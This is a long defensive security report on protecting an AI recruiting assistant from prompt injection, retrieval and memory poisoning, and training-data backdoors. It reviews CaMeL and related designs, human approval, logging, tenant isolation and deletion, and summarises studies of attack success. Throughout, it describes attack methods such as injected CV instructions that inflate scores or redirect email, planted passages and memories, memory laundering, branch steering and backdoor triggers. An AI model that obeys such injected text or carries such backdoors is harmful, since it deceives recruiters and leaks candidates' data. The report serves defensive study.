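Developers often ask for answers in JSON, a standard format with named fields, but valid JSON can contain an injection if a field, such as "comments", accepts free text. Fields limited to numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a short list are safer. Even a field for the candidate's name needs a length limit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar limit of 30 characters for function names in their design for a programming assistant.

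An answer in the required format can still be false. If an injection in a CV makes the model report 20 years of experience instead of two, the software still receives a valid number. The recruiter can catch the error more easily if the software also shows the passage the model took the number from.

### CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in it and built CaMeL in response, presenting the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison describes the flaw and the new system in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

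Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to email interview feedback to the agency named in a CV. In the dual LLM pattern, the model without tools is supposed to extract the agency's address, but an injection makes it return the attacker's address instead. The model with tools never reads the injection and follows the right steps, yet it sends the feedback to the attacker.

CaMeL adds a check on where data may go. For the recruiter's request, it would work like this:

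1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. The program opens the CV, finds the agency's address, fetches the feedback and sends the email. The planning model never sees the CV.
2. Software called an interpreter runs the program. It opens the CV and gives the text to a second model, which has no tools and must return an email address.
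3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Values inherit labels from whatever they came from, so an address taken from the CV counts as untrusted. The feedback has a label restricting it to company staff and registered agencies.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that someone has written for that tool. Here the policy checks whether the recipient may read the feedback. If the address belongs to a registered agency, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter blocks it or asks the recruiter.

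An injection in the CV can change the address the second model returns, but it can't add a step to the program or send the feedback to someone outside the permitted group. Neither protection requires a model to recognise the injection.

The design also helps protect privacy, because the company that supplies the planning model receives only the recruiter's request. The second model has an easier task, so an operator may be able to run a small one on its own computers and keep the CV there.

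### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated errands. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests support the security claim but show that CaMeL considerably reduces the number of tasks completed.

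Ma and colleagues ran both fixed and adaptive attacks and found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested. It also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. They note that rewording an injection shouldn't defeat CaMeL if its policies are correct, because the policies depend on where a value came from.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and gave each agent its own CaMeL. One of the researchers also worked on the original system. They tested 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. Average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it, and on GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show a benefit on that model. The researchers set no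 security policies, which would have checked where data may go, so these results come only from separating the plan from the data.

The same team measured how CaMeL affected task completion on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write a program that handles each tool's results before it has seen any, so the researchers had to add descriptions of what every tool returns. An ordinary agent can usually work this out as it goes.

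CaMeL looks less practical in a small test from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), where it completed only 27.5% of tasks. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.5% without a defence to 2.5%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean incoming text, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. These percentages would fit a set of 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. On this test alone, PromptArmor would be the better choice, but it relies on a model to recognise the injection, and defences of that kind have often failed once an attacker adapted to them.

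Other designs try to keep some of CaMeL's protection with fewer drawbacks. ROPE allows a sensitive detail in a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can be traced to the user. Ma and colleagues report that ROPE lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points and kept the attack success rate to 11% or less for every type of task, including open-ended ones. They built both ROPE and the benchmark used to test it, so a test by another team would be more convincing.

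### False values in a correct plan

CaMeL can't verify that a value is true. If the second model outputs 20 years as a candidate's experience, the interpreter records that the number came from the CV and continues. An email can likewise have the right recipient but false text.

False values can also determine which of the planned steps the assistant takes. Suppose the recruiter asks it to propose an interview to anyone who scores above 70. The program contains both outcomes from the start, so an injection that raises a CV's score above 70 triggers the interview proposal. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate CaMeL's guarantee, because the injection added no new step. To guard against it, the recruiter has to leave the decision to a person or base it on facts the software can check.

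CaMeL also handles open-ended requests poorly. If the recruiter writes "do whatever the hiring manager's email asks", the planning model can't list the steps without reading the email, which it must not do. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. A policy that is too loose lets data leak, while one that is too strict blocks ordinary work or requires repeated approvals.

### When agents give each other instructions

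Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent passes a task to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all ran CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of all the job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A second agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an injection, and a third sent the message.

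The database agent and the coordinator handled the records as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator put its summary, which contained the injection, in its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so its planning model processed the injection as a trusted request. The agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address.

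Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs in the team's benchmark worked this way. The team's remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel, and the labels stay attached to the data as it moves between agents. No attack succeeded against this version. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. Two protected agents may be less safe together than separately, so an operator who connects them needs to check how they exchange data.

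Another extension, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, which makes some rules hard to express, such as a company's requirement that a person eventually review every rejection. CaMeLoT converts the planning model's program into a map of its possible paths, and a second program searches the map for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives the path and tries to repair the plan.

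This can save work, since CaMeL might detect a missing approval only after the assistant had read hundreds of CVs. But CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans. It also can't check facts that emerge only when the plan runs, so CaMeL checks those.

### Asking a person

The Rule of Two and CaMeL both ask the user when a rule would otherwise block an action. An attentive recruiter who sees an unfamiliar recipient can stop a theft that every model missed, but it is hard to stay attentive when almost every email is harmless. If a recruiter is asked to approve 50 emails a day and one in every 1,000 is malicious (both numbers are invented), a malicious email will appear about once every 20 working days. By then, the recruiter will have learned to expect that each email is safe to approve.

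Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading requests they find annoying. Willison has the same worry about CaMeL, and notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Meta lists users blindly confirming warnings as one way its rule can fail. These warnings rest on informed judgment about habit rather than measurements of how often people approve injected actions.

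Even a careful person can only judge what the screen shows. An injection can hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters, and someone who isn't a programmer may not understand a computer command. Checking is even harder with a voice assistant, because the user would have to listen to the whole message. If the model describes its own action, an injection can make the description sound harmless. Ordinary software should therefore generate the approval screen. It can show the exact recipient and content, remove invisible characters, and mark an address that came from the CV.

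Asking for approval less often should mean each request gets more attention. The recruiter doesn't need to approve a search of public job titles, but should approve the first email to a new address. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but signing a contract is a new commitment and should require separate approval. OpenAI also points out that by the time an agent asks to send a message, it may already have read sensitive records, which might leak by another route. Approval therefore works better alongside limited access than in place of it.

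### Blocking the way out

An assistant without an email tool can still leak data through a web address in its reply, as EchoLeak showed. An operator can prevent this by displaying replies as plain text or by blocking external images and links. For its hypothetical travel assistant, Meta suggests opening only addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones the agent composed. This is stricter than approving whole websites, since an agent can add stolen data to an approved site's address.

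Data can still leak through a site on an approved list, as it did in EchoLeak. Before approving a site, an operator has to check whether it will fetch other addresses or forward requests to them.

Any code the assistant runs needs the same restriction, preferably in a closed environment that allows only the connections the task requires. But blocking links doesn't stop an injection from hiding data in the text of an email the recruiter did ask for. A policy like CaMeL's, which checks whether the recipient is among the content's permitted readers, suits that case better.

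### Failed tool calls as a warning

David C advises developers to keep enough records to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an injection, and failed tool calls can reveal their early attempts.

Limiting a model's privileges also makes its failed tool calls easier to interpret. Scoring a CV never requires sending an email, so if an assistant scoring a CV tries to call an email tool it doesn't have, either the CV contains an instruction or the model has made a mistake. An operator can run the assistant on a few thousand CVs known to be harmless, measure how often it makes such calls by mistake, and use that rate to set the threshold for an alarm.

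In CaMeL, the model that reads the CV has no tools, so an injection may not produce a failed tool call. The operator should watch for calls that a policy blocked and answers that didn't fit the required format. Neither kind of record will show a manipulated score or an attacker's earlier practice attempts elsewhere.

A warning helps only if someone can act on it. OpenAI recommends records that connect each action to the person who started the task, the agent that carried it out and the result. With these records, the operator can find the CV behind a blocked email and see what else the assistant did in that session. The operator should also be able to end the session and cancel its credentials immediately.

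Detailed logs contain the text of the CVs, so they need the same protection as the original files, especially if the company might later use them as training data. The logs also contain the injections, so if an engineer asks an assistant to summarise the week's alarms, the assistant will read the attacker's instructions again, this time with the engineer's privileges unless the software removes them first.

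## How can user uploads be kept out of shared search indexes and stored memory?

The safest default is to use an upload only in the conversation where the user shared it, and then delete it. If a company needs to keep some files, it can store them where the indexing software can't read them until a named person approves their release. Without such rules, a passage planted in a shared index can affect every later user whose question matches it, and a planted memory can affect the same user for months.

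### From one upload to every later user

An ingestion pipeline makes a file searchable. A CV goes through it in five steps:

1. A parser extracts the text.
2. Software splits the text into passages, often about a paragraph long.
3. An embedding model converts each passage into one list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. The software stores the passages and their numbers in an index.
5. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question into numbers too. It then gives the language model the few passages whose numbers are most similar.

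The fifth step does not depend on who wrote or uploaded a passage, so a candidate can word a CV to match the questions recruiters are likely to ask. The other passages in the index offer little protection, because the candidate's passage only has to outrank them on one question.

### Planted passages

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker can make a system give a chosen false answer by adding five texts to its database for each target question. One part of each text resembled the question so that the search would return the text, and the other part supported the false answer. In a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts, the attack succeeded for 97% of the target questions. The attacker could not read the database, query the language model or examine the search software.

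These texts contained false statements rather than instructions, so the attack was data poisoning but not prompt injection. A stored CV with a hidden command would be both. An operator has to consider both kinds of attack, because a detector trained to find commands may miss a false statement.

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* needed no inside access but had to add five texts for each question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced this to one. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that a single text is more realistic, since an attacker may be able to edit one public paragraph or internal page but not several. A job candidate who uploads one CV is similarly limited to a single text.

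Not all newer tests use a realistic database. The main experiment in *ToxicRAG* (2026) drew on the same collection of 2,681,468 texts but indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages. A planted passage competes with few others in such a small index, so a high success rate there is weak evidence that the attack would work on a company's full archive.

Defences that look for planted passages have had mixed results. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, in which combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing attack success to zero when 5% to 30% of the passages were planted. The system trains the search model to rank planted passages lower, then compares the language model's answers across different sets of passages. With five retrieved passages, the comparison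 takes six model runs per question. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate these defences by counting how many known attacks they stop. A zero on such a test doesn't show how well a defence works against an attacker who adapts.

### Planted memories

Many assistants save notes about a user's preferences and projects, then load them in later conversations. Some save these notes themselves by calling a tool. Others rely on a memory manager, a separate model that selects what to keep after the conversation. In both designs, text from an uploaded document can become a note that looks like the user's own preference.

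*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The attacker controlled only the document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code. The table covers the 200 false memories meant to change an agent's later actions. The last column gives the share of related later tasks that the memory influenced once it was in the model's input.

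| Model | Assistant saved the false memory | Memory manager saved it | Memory influenced a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |

Claude saved these memories much less often than the other models, but usually acted on one that was already stored. Across all stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

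The researchers also repeated some attacks by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so the results confirm that real products are vulnerable but don't measure how often a new attack would work.

Telling the assistant not to save memories from outside documents helped on some models. On Claude and Gemini, the best such instruction reduced the attack's success rate to zero, even when the attack was revised to get past it. On Kimi, with the same instruction, the original attack succeeded in 6.2% of cases for memories about preferences and behaviour, but the revised attack succeeded in 64.6%.

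How long a planted memory keeps affecting an agent depends on the memory system. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed one injection in a tool result and followed the agent through later sessions with five memory systems. When the injection was tuned to the system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 9% to 46% of later tasks. In a harder test, where the tasks covered several subjects and the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks and never succeeded against one system, Letta. But with another system, Memora, the attack still succeeded in at least one later task in 45% of test runs.

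Operators can reduce the risk by having agents save fewer memories and load them less freely. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Attacks planted a memory in 34% of cases in OpenClaw and 67% in Hermes. Of those memories, 17% in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes affected a later session. Hermes saves notes more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's memory is searched only when the agent requests it. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences, but both plausibly contributed to the result.

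### Sessions and quarantine

Most published measurements cover provenance labels and the separation of each customer's data from other customers' data. The case for session limits, quarantine, named approvers and complete deletion rests mainly on ordinary security practice.

Limiting an upload to one session prevents it from reaching later users. A recruiter who only wants a CV scored doesn't need it in a search index. Removing the assistant's memory tool when it opens a CV stops it from saving notes about the CV, but a separate memory manager will still read the conversation afterwards. The operator therefore has to exclude sessions with uploads from the memory manager's input, or pass the manager only what the recruiter typed.

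Some files need to be kept longer, for instance because the recruiter wants to consider a candidate for future vacancies. Such a file can stay in a quarantine store, a separate area for unreviewed content that indexing and training jobs cannot read. This keeps the file out of shared indexes until someone approves it.

The operator should use access permissions to keep uploads out of shared indexes and stored memory. A "do not index" tag on a file in an ordinary folder protects it only if every job checks the tag, and a new job may not. If the file is in the quarantine store and the indexing job's account has no permission to open that store, the job can't index the file even if it skips the check.

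Security Boulevard's *Securing AI pipelines against data poisoning*, a guide by the consultancy Clear Path Security, recommends giving quarantined data an owner and requiring a review before release. The guide covers training data and reports no measurements, but the same reasoning applies to a search index. Without an owner, quarantined files may wait indefinitely, or someone may release them all at once to clear the queue.

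### Separate indexes for separate customers

*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) points out that search software ranks documents by relevance, not by whether the user may read them. If several companies use the same recruitment software and share an index, one company's question can therefore return another's CVs. In the paper's tests without access checks, this happened in 98% to 100% of attempts.

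Their remedy attaches an owner to every passage during ingestion. A search then returns document *d* to user *u* for question *q* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. Arceo and Narsing report that this eliminated the leaks. They tested software that they help to build at Red Hat, but the result is easier to trust than a detector's perfect score, because the access check doesn't depend on the wording of the CV. It does depend on correct ownership labels and logins.

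The software should apply the access check during the search. If it first picks the ten closest passages and then removes those belonging to other companies, it may have nothing left, even though the recruiter's own company has relevant CVs. Filtering after the search keeps the data private but makes the search less useful as the shared index grows.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, also report eliminating leaks between customers in a test with 50,000 documents. They kept the passages and the access information in one database so a single query could check both.

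A separate index for each customer is stricter still, because a search that's missing its filter can't return another customer's passages. It costs more to run, but *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to tools, suggests this kind of partition. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in retrieval systems, says access controls must cover the embeddings as well as the documents.

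Keeping a separate index for each company doesn't protect a company from its own applicants. A candidate's CV belongs in that company's index, and its contents can still affect the company's recruiters. The company can limit this effect further by giving each vacancy its own index.

### Labels that stay with every passage

A provenance label records where a piece of text came from, who uploaded it, who may read it and when it expires. The software should fill in the label from the upload channel and the user's login, never from information in the document itself. It should copy the label to every passage of the document and to anything a model derives from those passages.

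A summary saved to memory can hide where its content came from. Louck (2026) calls this laundering in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* and gives the example of a web page that tells an agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves this as a note in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent acts on what appears to be its own note.

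*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an attack that looks harmless at first can still launder outside content, storing it in memory in a form that appears more authoritative. In one test with a small model, the attack succeeded immediately in only 8.3% of cases, but laundering occurred in 99%. Filtering by source after the content was summarized was too late, because the summary no longer showed where the content came from.

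Laundering can also affect assistants with no long-term memory. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) notes that the summariser must process the whole conversation, including any untrusted documents. Errors can cause a similar problem without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites research in which memory-writing models recorded permissions that nobody had granted.

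Like CaMeL, Louck's design carries labels forward, but it does so across sessions, so anything derived from an untrusted source remains untrusted. An untrusted note can inform an answer, but it can't determine who receives an email or payment unless two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user approves that exact action. Two copies of the same web page don't count as independent sources. If the assistant finds an agency's bank account in an old CV, for example, the company's supplier register and the bank could confirm it.

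Louck, who built both this design and the benchmark, reports that no attack succeeded against the design on eight models, while attacks that used laundering succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences. The guarantee holds only if the original labels are correct, and it covers only actions, so a false statement in a stored CV can still distort the assistant's answer.

### Why labels make poor search rankings

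An operator might also use labels to rank trusted passages higher. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this in Aegis, a memory system made by the author's company. The attack added 360 false memories, about 1.2% of the total, written as ordinary conversation and worded to match 120 questions. The share of questions Aegis answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Its content screening, which caught 83% of indirect injections in another test, rejected none of the false memories, which contained no instructions to detect.

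The ranking score adds points for similarity to the question and points for trust. An untrusted memory outranks an ordinary trusted one, if all else is equal, whenever its advantage in similarity is greater than

(trust weight × 0.7) / similarity weight

where 0.7 is the difference between the two trust ratings. With the product's default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the threshold is 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of about 0.32, because the attacker had copied the wording of the questions, and the default setting made no measurable difference.

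Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 moved the threshold to 0.544, and correct answers under attack rose to 47.5%. But when Karunanidhi labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted, with no attack, correct answers fell from 86% to 4% because the search stopped returning any untrusted memories that contained the answers.

That would make the system useless for a recruiter searching past applications, since every CV is untrusted. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved passages can be untrusted, but hasn't tested the idea. It also wouldn't help in an index that contains only CVs. Labels are more useful here for deciding who may read a passage and what an agent may do with it.

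### Promotion to a shared store

Promotion moves a file from quarantine into a store that other people can search. A named person who knows why the file needs to be there should have to approve the move, so that files aren't shared by default.

The system should record who approved the file, where it may go and when it expires, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The indexing job can then reject any version the approver didn't see. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a guidance page, lists hashes among the ways to check a document's integrity. A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, not that its contents are true.

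Approval doesn't make the CV trusted, so its passages keep their untrusted label and the assistant still loses privileges when it reads them.

### When a model does the reviewing

A company with thousands of uploads may want a language model to label, summarise or approve them, but the model has to read untrusted content to do so. A CV, for example, can contain an injected instruction to approve the file, write a reassuring summary for the human approver, or pass instructions to the next model in the pipeline.

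This is a practical problem, since memory managers often saved the false memories in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. Dash and colleagues repeated malicious content throughout a model's input so that it would seem important during automatic summarization. The content entered memory in 45% of cases in OpenClaw and 85% in Hermes.

Adding a detector doesn't stop every memory attack. PromptArmor caught 84% of those that contained obvious commands but only 42.5% of those worded as ordinary facts or past experience.

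The fixed output formats that suit CV scoring help here too. The reviewing model could be limited to returning "no concern found" or "needs specialist review". The software can hold a file back when the model returns "needs specialist review", but it shouldn't lift any restriction because the model returns "no concern found". An injection that changes the verdict can then remove a warning, but it can't promote the file.

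The model can also pick a subject from a fixed list or give the page number of a suspicious passage. It shouldn't decide who owns a file or who may read it, because the software can get that information from the login. If the operator wants a written summary, the software should label it untrusted and keep it away from any model with tools. The human approver should see the original page and the extracted text, not just the model's summary.

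These limits come from what the software does with each output. The tests of memory managers and summaries used models that could write freely, so they don't measure how often an injection would change a verdict chosen from fixed options.

### Deleting everything made from a file

Deleting a CV from a folder doesn't remove its passages from an index. The operator also has to delete the extracted text, the embeddings, any summaries and memories based on the CV, and stored copies of earlier answers. Backups need an expiry date, and anyone who restores a backup has to repeat the deletions made since it was created.

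Every derived item needs the identifier of each file it came from, so that the deletion job can find the item without opening the CV. If a summary draws on several CVs, the software can delete the summary and create a new one from the remaining files.

*MemoryDojo* shows why deleting the first copy may not be enough. An agent that acts on a planted memory may record what it did, creating another memory with the same content. With the tuned attack on the A-MEM memory system, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one of these newer copies. In 13%, the newer copies were the only planted content retrieved, so deleting the original would not have kept planted content out of those sessions. These results show a need for deletion, but Yang and colleagues didn't test how well any deletion method works.

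### One CV from upload to expiry

The table follows a CV that the recruiter wants to keep for a future vacancy.

| Stage | What the system does | Who or what may read the CV |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Records the uploader, company, vacancy and expiry date, then checks and cleans the file | The isolated upload gate |
| Scoring | Places the text in one session | The assistant in that session, without tools for email or memory |
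| End of session | Deletes the file and its text, or moves them to quarantine if the recruiter asks to keep them | No model |
| Review | Waits for a decision | A model limited to fixed verdicts, and the named approver |
| Promotion | Checks the hash, splits the text and labels every passage | The indexing job for that company |
| Later search | Checks the user's permission during the search | The search software, and the assistant of a recruiter with access to that vacancy |
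| Expiry | Deletes everything that carries the CV's identifier | No model; the deletion job needs only the identifier |

The jobs that write long-term memories never read the CV. If the recruiter wants the assistant to remember that the company prefers candidates with logistics experience, they can type that in a session without uploads.

An injection that gets past the upload gate can distort the first score, but it disappears when the session ends unless the recruiter asks to keep the file. If the recruiter does and the approver misses the injection, it can affect recruiters who search that vacancy until the CV expires. It can't reach another company's recruiters, and that company's CVs aren't in the same index.

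## How can user uploads be kept out of training data?

An operator should exclude every upload from training by default, and let training jobs read only datasets that a named person has approved. Copies of an uploaded CV can reach training through logs, ratings and support tickets, so blocking the upload folder isn't enough. In experiments, a few hundred planted items have been enough to change a model, and removing an item's influence afterwards usually requires retraining the model.

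### How a CV gets into training by accident

Suppose the recruiter asks for a score, finds it unfair and clicks the thumbs-down button. The company has never decided to train a model on CVs, but this one can still end up in a training set by several routes:

| Where the CV goes | How it gets there | How it can reach training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | The software saves the model's full input so that staff can investigate attacks | An engineer exports a month of logs as examples of real use |
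| Ratings | The software saves the thumbs-down with the conversation | A training job learns from all rated replies |
| Support ticket | The recruiter attaches the CV to a complaint | Another team trains a support assistant on old tickets |
| Fine-tuning set | A developer collects conversations that went well | The next version of the assistant learns from them |
| Evaluation set | A tester saves the CV as a difficult case | Developers train on the cases the model got wrong |
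| Labelling queue | A contractor reads the CV and writes a better assessment | The corrected answer becomes a training example |

The permissions on an uploaded file don't protect copies of its text in the conversation logs, the ticket system or the labelling queue. Even if a quarantine store keeps training jobs away from the file, a job that can read the logs can still read the text. All three systems therefore need the same restriction as the quarantine store, and each copy needs the original's provenance label.

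### Learned patterns and memorised details

A hidden instruction in a CV can affect the model only while the text is in its input, because reading the CV doesn't change the model's weights. Training does change the weights, so what a model learns from one person's file can affect everyone who uses the model.

If the hidden line worked, the log now contains the CV and an inflated score. Fine-tuning the model on that conversation as an example of good work trains it to give high scores to CVs with similar lines. One example will probably make little difference, but many consistent ones could. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web repeat a few templates, and hundreds of candidates might similarly copy one line from the same source without coordinating. Accidental poisoning of this kind is an inference, because the experiments below all used deliberately planted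 data.

Training can also make a model memorise private details, such as a candidate's address, and repeat them to a stranger. This can happen without any malicious text, so an injection detector will not prevent it. Replacing the names and addresses in a CV that contains malicious text protects the candidate's privacy but leaves that text in place. Excluding the CV from training prevents both problems.

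### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to describe poisoning by share, such as 0.1%, which made large models seem safer because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

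The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and repeated each setup three times, training 72 models in total.

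The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on about 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data didn't protect it.

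Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a company might do with its own logs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study is strong evidence that even a small share of poisoned data can be harmful, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can make any model do anything. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data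 slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

### Backdoors in agents

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, with a backdoor meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They also put the models through the later stages of training, using only clean data to turn them into agents that run computer commands.

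The trigger was either ordinary text that could appear in the victim's own work or a rare string that the attacker had to place in something the agent would read, as in an indirect injection. The researchers tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
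| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Ending with training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. Larger models were more vulnerable, which is worrying, but all three models are small, and nobody has shown that the trend holds for models as large as commercial ones.

The attack also needed far more documents than the gibberish backdoor. A 0.1% share amounted to about 500,000 documents, which a job candidate could not plausibly upload. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the poisoned text that reliably planted the gibberish backdoor in the 250-document study. An attacker therefore can't assume that a more complicated behaviour will be as easy to plant. The researchers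 did not test the ordinary trigger at this lower level, so 1.4% isn't an upper limit for the attack in general.

Poisoned documents worked much better when they described the behaviour in ordinary prose than when they demonstrated it in imitation conversations. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate on the largest model was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for conversations. An upload filter that checks for chat formatting would miss the more effective prose documents.

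Attackers need far fewer examples when they can write both the request and the answer in a fine-tuning set. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the attack succeed on over 90% of requests with the trigger. Requests without it almost never produced a harmful answer, so an ordinary safety test would have found nothing wrong.

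Someone who uploads a CV normally writes only the input, but a successful prompt injection can let them dictate the assistant's answer too. If the operator then trains on the log, the uploader has in effect written a complete training example. Operators that train on their logs should therefore leave out any conversation that contained untrusted content, even if the reply looks good.

### What one user can change through ratings

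Many providers use people's ratings to improve their models. Ratings seem safer than uploaded documents because users can only approve or reject what the model wrote. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could still plant false information through ratings.

The simulated attacker used prompts that made the model reply sometimes accurately and sometimes falsely, then rated the false replies positively. In most experiments the training set had 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest representing ordinary feedback. The main results are for Zephyr-7B-beta, a small downloadable model. The researchers mostly trained it with KTO, a method that learns from separate positive and negative ratings.

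One experiment tested whether an attack could make a model say that a made-up animal existed. The model chose this false answer in 5% of two-option multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the 51% result mainly shows that the model had lost its preference for the correct answer rather than adopted the false one.

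For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. It was still 73% in an experiment with 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, so ordinary users' ratings did not weaken the attack much.

However, the model rarely repeated these falsehoods when it had to answer in its own words. At the usual amounts of poisoned data, the attack had no clear effect on open questions about the animal or the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time, but no real service would plausibly let one account supply that much of its training data.

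Insecure code was easier to plant. After the attack, the model wrote code with a known security weakness in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already write than to make it contradict facts it has learned. A recruiter's assistant can already write a favourable assessment, so ratings might shift its scores more easily than its factual knowledge, though nobody has tested this on CVs.

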